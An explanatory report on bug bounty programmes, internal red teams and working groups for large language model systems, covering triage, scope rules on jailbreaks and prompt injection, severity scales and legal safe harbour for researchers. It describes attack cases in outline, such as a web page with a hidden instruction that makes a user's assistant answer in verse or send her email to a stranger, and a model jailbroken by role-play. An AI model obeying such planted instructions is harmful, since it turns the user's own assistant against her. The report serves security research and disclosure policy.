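# Bug bounty programmes and security working groups for large language model systems

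## How bug bounties, working groups and internal red teams operate

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who find flaws in its products and report them under published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, and companies that build or deploy large language models (LLMs) now make them too. These companies also employ internal red teams, which attack their products to find weaknesses before anyone else does, and send people to working groups, where several organisations write security guidance together or share findings. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague, head of the bounty platform HackerOne, cited the company's own research, in which the number of programmes covering AI products doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose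 222%.

### The parts of an LLM system

Outsiders usually test an LLM system, meaning the model together with the filters, application, tools and accounts around it, rather than the model alone. Suppose a woman signs in to her account and asks an assistant to read an email from her dentist and put the appointment in her calendar. The application, which is ordinary web or phone software, adds the operator's instructions to her request and passes the text to the model. A safeguard classifier, which is a separate model, checks inputs or outputs for forbidden content. The language model produces either an answer or a call to a tool, and the tool opens the mailbox or writes to the calendar.

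The model can fail by producing text that its developer trained it to refuse. The classifier can fail by missing harmful text or blocking harmless text, and it may cover only a small part of what the developer forbids. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a programme in which outsiders attacked Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers follow a list of principles about allowed and disallowed content and concentrate on a few harms, such as chemical and biological weapons, so a request on another forbidden subject can pass them even when they work as intended.

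The application can have the long-standing flaws of web software, such as showing one customer's data to another. Tools make flaws more serious because an agent (an LLM system that acts through tools) can send, buy or delete things in response to text that a stranger wrote. Flaws at the account layer let people evade bans or bypass checks against automated sign-ups. When OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety problems, it gave agents and accounts separate categories.

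The layers also make a flaw hard to describe. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that Anthropic's model, Claude, comes in several versions and modes, and that users reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and other companies' products. A flaw may appear in only one of those combinations. Developers told the researchers that engineers need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location to fix a flaw, yet most of the reporting systems the researchers surveyed ask for the model's name and leave the rest to free text.

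### Flaw, vulnerability, jailbreak, prompt injection

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms. Longpre and colleagues define it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist even if there is no attacker and nobody has been harmed. For example, a children's homework helper has a flaw if it recommends a betting site when a pupil asks about probability.

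A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of data. A chat application that lets one customer read the titles of another customer's conversations has a vulnerability, even if the language model is not involved. Usage varies, and Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that security professionals favour "vulnerability" and safety engineers favour "hazard".

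A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Say a company has set its assistant never to swear, and a user gets it to swear by casting it as a pirate in a play. He has jailbroken it. (A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests, and it is far harder to find.)

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a model reads, and that the model then obeys as an instruction. For example, a recipe page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to answer in rhyme. When a user asks her assistant to summarise the recipe, the summary comes back in verse. The user here is the victim, not the attacker, and if her assistant can also read her mail, an attacker could use the planted line to do something more harmful.

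Researchers disagree about whether AI vulnerabilities need their own category. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe two positions. One view is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules a model has inferred from data, whereas ordinary software runs on instructions people wrote. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. The outcome view handles prompt injection well when the result is a recognisable harm, such as a leaked mailbox. It is much less useful for the swearing pirate example, where no secret has leaked and no account has been broken into.

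### One report, from scope page to publication

Many companies use a platform to run their bounties. The common ones for LLM bounties are Bugcrowd, which OpenAI uses, and HackerOne, which Anthropic uses. The platform publishes the rules, brings in researchers, checks incoming reports and handles the rewards. The company decides which findings qualify, sets the reward amounts and fixes the vulnerabilities.

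For example, a researcher might suspect that text on a web page can make a company's browsing assistant reveal a user's calendar to a stranger. She would start with the scope page, which lists the products open to testing, the rules and the rewards. It usually also includes a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within the rules. Bugcrowd, whose staff help customers write this page, advises them to give each researcher two accounts and, where possible, a copy of the product separate from the live one. She can then act as both attacker and victim without exposing real users' calendars.

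When a test works, the researcher writes it up. Under HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, the report should include a specific title, numbered steps, evidence and an account of what an attacker could realistically do. Submission forms vary widely in length. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on the form for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Longer forms make reports quicker to check but discourage people from submitting them.

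The next step is triage, the sorting of reports. At Bugcrowd, an engineer verifies that the submission is valid, reproducible, in scope and not a duplicate of something the company already has. Reproducibility is a difficult requirement for LLM systems because they can respond differently to the same input. For hijacked agents, OpenAI requires that the attack succeed at least half the time. Lee (2026), HackerOne's head of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that software agents now process close to half of the company's incoming reports, the clear-cut ones, and that researchers can send an automatically closed report back to a person by commenting on it.

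If the report passes screening, the engineer rates its severity. Bugcrowd uses a public list of vulnerability types with five grades, from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational), which earns nothing. The company then makes its own assessment. Bugcrowd asks it to do this within five days, because researchers tend to stop participating when waits are long. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, part of the software company's staff handbook, describes the company's side of the work. Employees review the platform's validation, calculate a score on CVSS (a common scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities), and open an internal ticket with a due date.

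Companies may pay the researcher before or after fixing the flaw. At Bugcrowd, the company pays when it accepts the report, before the flaw is fixed. HackerOne's guide is less clear. Its table of times, which it calls placeholders, puts payment about two weeks after submission, but later in the guide payment typically follows the fix. To fix the flaw in the calendar case, engineers might stop the assistant from sending calendar data to unfamiliar addresses, which is an ordinary software change. Or they might retrain the model or its classifier to resist planted instructions, which makes the attack less likely but seldom rules it out. HackerOne has a retesting stage in which the researcher checks the fix. Bugcrowd warns companies against closing a report early, because a second report of the same flaw would then earn a second reward.

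Publication is the last step, and many reports are never published. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected parties first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. On HackerOne, either side may ask to publish a closed report, in full or as a summary, and the setting the company has chosen determines what happens if it does not answer. One setting makes a resolved report public within 30 days unless the company refuses. Another keeps it private until the company agrees, and a third does not allow publication.

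Reports also raise or lower a researcher's reputation, which brings her invitations. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds seven points, one that shows no valid, reproducible issue subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten.

### Public, invite-only and time-limited programmes

Any researcher on the platform can join a public programme, while only invited researchers can see the rules of a private one. According to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*, every programme there starts as private and may stay so indefinitely. This helps limit the workload, since the number of reports can rise five- to tenfold when a programme becomes public. HackerOne recommends that, before making its programme public, a company invite more than 100 researchers, receive ten vulnerability reports and meet the platform's standards for response times. Private programmes on Bugcrowd also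 tend to add products and raise rewards as they admit more researchers over time, according to Bugcrowd's *Viewing and Accepting Program Invitations*.

Private programmes limit what the public can learn. The essay *If your bug bounty program is private why do you have it* (2018), by a researcher who had filed reports through both platforms, compares the platforms to icebergs because most of their programmes are out of sight. Participants in private programmes generally may not discuss what they reported, or even mention that the programme exists. The researcher concluded that private programmes help the platforms' revenue and otherwise do harm. That is one participant's judgement, but the secrecy he describes means that published bounty findings are a small and unrepresentative part of the whole.

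A time-limited programme runs for weeks and usually concentrates on one question. In May 2025, Anthropic ran an invite-only programme in which outsiders attacked classifiers it had not yet released. It closed on 18 May, and four days later the participants moved to a new programme on a new model. OpenAI's bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological questions followed a similar course. Applications opened on 23 April 2026, with a deadline in June (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the exercise into an ongoing private programme, for which researchers apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Short campaigns suit a company that wants to test a particular safeguard before a launch, but they leave open what happens when someone finds a flaw after the campaign closes.

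Some companies offer only a vulnerability disclosure programme, which gives people a channel and rules for reporting vulnerabilities but does not pay them. Piao and colleagues say reporters usually receive recognition and some protection from legal action in return. Of the 264 AI vendors they examined, 96 had no channel for outside reports.

### Internal red teams

heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* defines red teams as groups that try to get past security measures in a simulated attack. At an LLM developer the work usually starts from a policy, such as a ban on helping with fraud. Testers write prompts that try to break it, or set another model to generate such prompts in bulk. They score the answers, pass the failures to the colleagues who train the model and its classifiers, and run the same attacks again on the next version. Employees can work on unreleased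 models, read internal logs and switch a classifier off to see what it was hiding, none of which an outsider can normally do. Their weakness is that they are few and know the product as its makers intended it. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws themselves, particularly once customers put a system to uses that nobody foresaw during development. Internal findings also affect what outsiders earn. Bugcrowd lets a company upload the issues it already knows about, so that a researcher who finds one of them again gets a duplicate notice and no money. A company that skips the upload should expect to pay.

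### Working groups

A working group is a standing body of people from several organisations, most of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere. Some groups write guidance. They meet regularly, divide a document into parts, circulate drafts for comment and publish a numbered version, which they revise as attacks change. A familiar example is the list of LLM application risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation. Other groups exchange findings less publicly, under agreements about who may see them. Neither kind normally pays researchers or repairs products. Working groups exist because a flaw in one company's model often affects another's, and ordinary reporting channels do little about that. Longpre and colleagues found that companies do not pass on reports by default, so someone who discovers a flaw shared by several companies' systems has to report it to each company separately.

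### From Netscape to ChatGPT

In 1995, Netscape began paying people who reported bugs in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. In 2005, the security firm TippingPoint started the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities in other companies' software from independent researchers and tells the makers before it publishes anything. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, gave companies access to a large group of researchers and to staff who triage reports, and bounties spread well beyond the large technology firms. The United States government opened its first bounty programme, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016.

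OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme on 11 April 2023, less than five months after it released ChatGPT. It offered between $200 and $20,000 per finding, and Bugcrowd handled submissions and payment (OpenAI, 2023). According to SC Media, the programme rewarded 14 vulnerabilities on its first day, at an average of $1,287.50 each. The maximum reward has since risen to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026).

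None of that money was for jailbreaks. The rules excluded the content of the model's prompts and responses unless it had a further security effect that OpenAI could verify. The excluded examples that BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduced begin with jailbreaks. OpenAI directed such reports to a separate form and paid no reward for them. TechTarget quoted OpenAI's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That description is fair, because bounty programmes are designed for reports that an engineer can eventually mark as resolved, and retraining a model against one jailbreak may leave a slightly reworded version working.

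## What programmes accept as a bug and what they let researchers do

OpenAI's decision to leave jailbreaks out of its 2023 bounty was typical. Piao and colleagues read AI companies' published reporting policies and found eleven that took a position on jailbreaking, eight of which refused such reports. These choices affect what outsiders look for, since few people will spend a week on a flaw when they would earn nothing and might lose their account.

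### What 264 AI vendors publish

The researchers built their sample from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories, counting each company once. This gave 264 vendors, from makers of frontier models to sellers of applications and training tools. They excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each vendor's policy by searching bounty platforms, the web, the vendor's site and its security.txt file, a standard file with instructions for reporting vulnerabilities. They found 168 documents, searched them for AI terms and sorted the 422 relevant passages by theme. Two of the researchers sorted the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

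Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bounty, 16% took reports without paying, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that build their own models did best, with 48% mentioning AI and 8% lacking a channel. Among data-science platforms, 68% had no channel, perhaps because outsiders cannot easily reach such products to attack them.

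Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors (17%) proactive because these companies give some instructions for reporting AI flaws, though the quality varies a lot. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, describe what they will accept and give examples. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or the names of attacks to an existing list. The other eight take AI reports only through an unpaid side channel. OpenAI was among those eight when the researchers collected their data, before it opened its safety bounty.

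The silent profile covers 115 vendors (44%) that do not mention AI in their policies. A silent vendor may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has no rules on them but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. The restrictive profile covers 103 vendors (39%). The label is a little harsh, because 96 of them have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright. Of those seven, Tripadvisor has refused them since 2018, and the Brazilian bank Nubank describes its refusal as temporary.

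In the policies that mention AI, the researchers counted 140 statements that a type of flaw is in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation (acting beyond one's permissions) | 8 | 0 |
| Authentication (getting past a login) | 2 | 0 |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
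| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Inference (working out what the training data held) | 4 | 1 |
| Adversarial example (input altered to cause an error) | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
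| Others | 3 | 4 |

These counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages, which do not always agree. The introduction gives acceptance rates of 17% for hallucination and 45% for harmful output, while the body gives 14% and 42%. The counts give 14% (one in seven) and 45% (ten in 22). Most of the numbers are small, so a few vendors could shift them by changing their rules.

Vendors agree most about flaws that they define by what an attacker gains, such as another customer's data, and are much less willing to accept those they define by how the model behaves. So how a researcher describes her finding can matter. If a jailbreak makes a chatbot reveal a stranger's address, she would do better to report it as a leak of personal data than as a jailbreak.

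### Four large programmes side by side

The four best-known developers with bounties accept different kinds of reports. OpenAI created its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and its staff can move reports between this programme and the older security one. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a single programme for flaws in the company's AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes its scope. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of its assistant. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays only for jailbreaks.

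| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, including rude answers and facts that a search engine would find | Security bounty; occasional private campaigns on jailbreaks |
| Google, AI programme (SecurityWeek) | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data, theft of model parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems as such | Feedback button in the product |
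| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts, content problems | "AI derived harm" option in the reporting portal |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed answers to harmful biological questions | Narrow jailbreaks, conventional vulnerabilities | Separate disclosure policy |

Microsoft's test is the simplest to apply. To qualify, a prompt injection must have a security impact on someone other than the attacker. The same wording applies to the business version of Copilot. On a Microsoft podcast (2024), Andrew Paverd of Microsoft said the company looks at what an injection enables, such as harm to other users. Reports that only show a chatbot saying something odd therefore tend to be rejected.

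Google excludes prompt injection but accepts leaks and account changes that an injection could cause, so it probably pays for the result regardless of the method. OpenAI names prompt injection in its rules but sets conditions. An attack that hijacks an agent must meet the 50% success rule, and researchers must show "plausible and material harm" from any other harmful action by an agent. OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside its categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and engineers could take a distinct step to fix it.

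Microsoft may also decline to pay for a whole class of vulnerability if its engineers are already working on a broad fix, and outsiders cannot easily check this before they start. It sends anyone who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model to OpenAI, so a researcher who tests Copilot may first have to work out which company's component failed.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks and harmful content

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* defends the exclusion of jailbreaks on three grounds. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so staff cannot easily judge the harm. It is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case no complete fix exists. In the first year of rewards for generative AI, Google received more than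 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change.

Google also said that a flaw can be hard to reproduce, even with a clear report and a video. Closely related models answer differently, and later tuning can make a flaw disappear and come back. When staff fail to reproduce a reported flaw, they cannot tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour occurs only about once in a hundred tries. If the tries are independent, a tester would need about 230 for a 90% chance of seeing such a flaw at least once.

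OpenAI's 50% rule avoids the need for many repeat tests. When an attack works half the time, four tries give a 94% chance of seeing it succeed. But the rule also excludes attacks that would be useful to criminals. If a criminal planted an instruction that succeeds one time in ten in an email to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, he would hijack about a thousand of the assistants. The same attack, reported by a researcher, would not meet the threshold.

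Other vendors give similar reasons. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors that pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact, seven that called the behaviour expected, five that said they could not reproduce it and four that accepted the flaw as a low risk. Only two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not directly fix it. OpenAI's 2023 explanation is therefore among the less common ones, though it may be the most fundamental.

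Some harms come from features working as intended. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature and call for protection against large-scale misuse. For example, a model that can write charity appeals can also write fraudulent ones. Piao and colleagues compare this with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop working on abusive or false text. Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses of AI that are already possible with other tools, and OpenAI similarly excludes facts that a search engine would find.

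Finally, companies argue that a bounty is the wrong channel. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that the feedback button in a Google product records the model version and the user's context, which most reporting forms do not ask for. They also say that the remedy is to train the whole model over the long term.

The weakest of these arguments is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. A man can jailbreak an assistant in his own session to write threats to his former wife, and they harm her even if she never uses the product. The lack of a complete fix does not justify treating jailbreaks differently from prompt injection either, because prompt injection has no complete fix and several developers still pay for reports of it. Duplicate reports are a more serious obstacle for a scheme that pays per finding. Anthropic avoids this problem by asking for one method that works across a fixed set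 of questions, but it therefore ignores almost every other jailbreak.

The exclusions cover many of the harms the public hears about. Piao and colleagues matched vendors in their sample with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them. The database relies heavily on press reports, and the press covers an offensive chatbot more readily than a quietly repaired leak, so the mismatch is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

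People who find such harms can usually still report them, for example through Google's feedback button or Microsoft's portal. But they are not paid, and those who use a feedback button have no severity rating to dispute and no report to publish later. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track these reports, watch for trends and share data with outside researchers, but they do not ask for payment. Tracking seems a better fit than a bounty because biased answers prove little individually, and engineers might find a pattern they could train against by looking at a thousand of them.

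### Four cases near the boundary

Suppose a hidden instruction in a web page makes a user's assistant send her latest email to a stranger. OpenAI would accept this as a bug if the attack worked at least half the time. Google would accept it as a leak of sensitive data, and Microsoft would accept it because the victim is not the attacker. Anthropic would not pay for it under its jailbreak programme. Anthropic directs reports of conventional vulnerabilities to its disclosure policy, but does not list prompt injection among its examples. The case is otherwise easy, because a stolen email is a familiar harm with an obvious victim.

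A rude answer clearly does not qualify as a bug. OpenAI uses rude language as its example of a jailbreak that does not qualify, and the other companies would treat it as a content problem or ignore it. The case is harder if an attacker plants text that makes a user's assistant insult her, because there is now a victim and an outsider has taken control of her assistant. Microsoft would still want a security impact, and OpenAI a harmful action or a leak, so the report would probably not earn a bounty.

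A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation, and many researchers have got chatbots to reveal theirs. Microsoft excludes these leaks, whether full or partial. Google's 2023 rules accepted them only if the prompt held sensitive information. Google's approach makes more sense, since a prompt about tone and formatting is of little use to an attacker, while one that contains a database password could be very useful. Putting the password in the prompt is the more serious mistake in that case. OpenAI pays for vulnerabilities that expose its proprietary information but does not specify whether a system prompt counts.

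The last case involves no language model. Twitter used an algorithm to crop photographs for previews, and in 2020 users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces over black ones. In 2021 the company published the code and held a bias bounty, a contest with prizes for people who could demonstrate harms in the algorithm. The winner generated artificial faces, changed them a little at a time and showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

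No single crop would have made a valid bug report, because a preview must leave something out. The bias was visible only to someone who compared many pictures, and Twitter could reward that work because it had set up the contest to judge harm rather than security flaws. Google and Microsoft would now probably treat a comparable finding as a content problem, and Anthropic's bounty would not cover it. OpenAI might consider it under its case-by-case rule. Twitter could fix the problem by ending automatic cropping, but engineers have no such simple fix for a language model that gives slightly worse advice to people with foreign names.

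Some bias bounties still exist. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for what it calls AI bias testing, and that some vendors set specific prices for bias in 2024.

### Bans, lawsuits and illegal material

Researchers also need to know whether testing a product could expose them to legal action. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour, meaning a promise of legal protection, in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that do not. Vendors that mention AI tend to have fuller policies in general, which probably explains most of the difference.

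A developer's safe harbour may not cover research into jailbreaking. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the rules of seven developers. Most of the safe harbours they found covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. The terms of service prohibited jailbreaking and other attempts to get round a model's safeguards, even by researchers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher could follow the rules as she understood them and still lose her protection. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised the study as finding that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

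In the United States a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows them over circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how well either law fits an attack made by typing sentences into a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues point out, however, that when OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

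Account bans are a more immediate risk. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most of all, Midjourney, an image-generation company. Their co-author Reid Southen, an artist, had helped show that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images. The company suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult once the company has blocked the user's credit card and email address. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

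Much of this evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and they withheld most details to protect the people concerned. They acknowledge that the sample leaves out anyone too worried to start this kind of research. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The evidence is not enough to estimate how often companies ban honest researchers, but fear of a ban seems to influence what people study. According to the paper, some choose milder topics or stick to text because images might cause more offence. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and attack on their own computers without risking an account ban.

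A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal law. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, and the law may make no exception for someone trying to show that an image generator can produce them. Longpre and colleagues warn that asking a model for certain material can be illegal, whatever the purpose. They recommend that governments publish clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbour, which may require legislation. Until then, outsiders cannot safely test whether an image model can produce sexual images of children.

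### Confidentiality and the right to publish

Anthropic gives the people it admits to its jailbreak programme a free version of its latest model, with the live classifiers in place, and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to publish the test questions, the names of other participants, or details of the models and safeguards. They also may not publish a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has dealt with it. Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely.

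There is a good case for some of this secrecy, because a method that extracts biological weapons advice may work on other companies' models, and retraining may not stop every variant of it. Secrecy is harder to justify for jailbreaks that no longer work, since other researchers could learn from them and the public could judge how well the safeguards had held up. Anthropic's rules on publishing are looser for ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a hole in its website, than for holes in its classifiers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes a policy in which the company supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

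Google is more permissive. In its review of the first year of AI rewards, it used the slogan "we buy bugs, not silence" and explained that it pays only if researchers give reasonable notice before publication and allow time for a fix, but does not try to control what they disclose. It also pointed out that researchers can rely on the exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work in its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

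According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will itself automatically publish any report to its main reward programme that is submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earns at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits. The rule does not apply to special events or grants that may involve unreleased products. This exception could keep some jailbreak findings private, because Google had earlier planned to pay for jailbreak research through targeted grants.

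### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal and what followed

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules. It would cover every behaviour the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks and harmful content. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of researchers who meet the same conditions.

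The proposed protection would depend on conduct, which a company or a court can examine afterwards, so criminals could not gain it just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it for fraud would have broken the conditions and would have no more protection than before. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for bans. The software that suspends accounts checks only for forbidden requests, and a careful researcher's requests can look exactly like a criminal's.

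The paper offers two ways to deal with this. In one, companies let universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own access keys and take responsibility for misuse traced to them. In the other, companies suspend accounts as they do now but provide a transparent appeal, preferably with independent review, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. Advance approval would prevent interruptions but favours people with institutional connections, and the paper concedes that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out their critics. Anyone could appeal, but a researcher could lose weeks of work while waiting.

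OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the authors found the new boundary ambiguous. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, then took the argument to American policymakers. They argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not yet done the same for people who study AI safety.

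Bounty platforms have gone further than legislators. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbour covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. A shop that builds its assistant on another developer's model can therefore offer safe harbour for testing the assistant, but it cannot stop that developer from banning a tester.

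HackerOne addresses the "sole discretion" problem by telling customers that they should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. But the AI safe harbour is optional, while the platform's older one for security research is on by default for new programmes. Adopting the AI safe harbour does not change a programme's scope, so a company can authorise work on jailbreaks and still pay nothing for them. HackerOne's announcement also contains no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open, which was half of the 2024 proposal.

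Official protection still mostly covers conventional security research. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research, and the company has asked the department for guidance. Researchers have also petitioned for an exemption from copyright law's ban on circumventing technical locks so they can study bias in AI systems. In January 2026 HackerOne was still citing such an exemption as a recommendation.

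The European Union has concentrated on access for selected experts. Under its AI Code of Practice, as Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, companies that sign must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks. Companies are excused if a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators receive much deeper access than bounty hunters, including to a model's internal activations and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They must have relevant expertise and follow strict confidentiality rules, so these provisions do little for an ordinary user who discovers a flaw in a chatbot.

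## How severity and rewards are set

After accepting a report, a company decides how severe the flaw is. That rating usually determines how quickly engineers fix the flaw and how much the researcher earns, so the company and the researcher often argue about it. Earlier studies that Piao and colleagues reviewed found that these disputes regularly frustrated bug hunters. For ordinary software, both sides can refer to a common severity scale. Developers proposed two scales for jailbreaks in 2026, but there is no agreed one.

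### Why the usual scale fits LLM flaws badly

Many companies score software vulnerabilities on CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* gives the bands as low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. The score depends partly on how easily an attacker can use the flaw, such as whether they can reach it over the internet and whether they need an account, and partly on what they could damage, such as the secrecy or accuracy of data or the availability of a service. Assessors can then adjust the score for other factors, such as whether a fix exists.

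The US standards agency NIST gave Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021, a severity score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024). It affected Log4j, a logging tool built into a great many Java applications, and let attackers run code on a server without logging in.

CVSS is poorly suited to scoring attacks that work only some of the time. In version 3.1, an assessor rates an attack's complexity as either low or high. A remote flaw that gives an attacker full control of one system, without needing an account or a click from a victim, scores 9.8 if the complexity is low and 8.1 if it is high. The high-complexity score is 8.1 whether the attack works one time in two or one time in a thousand.

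A jailbreak's reliability matters less when the attacker can retry without penalty and recognise a good answer. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 independent tries, so the low success rate hardly protects anyone. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticises OpenAI's 50% rule for this reason. But if the attacker cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, a jailbreak that gives 19 wrong answers in 20 is almost useless.

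The essay also quotes OpenAI's programme page as accepting high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. This is more lenient than the 50% rule in the company's announcement, so a researcher whose attack works one time in five cannot easily tell which standard will apply.

A bigger problem is how CVSS measures harm. When a jailbreak gets a model to write working malware, nobody has stolen or damaged anything on the developer's system. An assessor who took the questions literally would answer "none" for all three kinds of damage, giving a score of zero. The harm happens later, on someone else's computer, and depends partly on whether the attacker could have got equally good malware elsewhere.

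### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, after restoring its suspended Claude Fable 5 model to service, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Anthropic was developing the scale with its partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to use AI to secure software, so that developers and governments could discuss a jailbreak's risk in the same terms. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of such jailbreaks in Fable 5.

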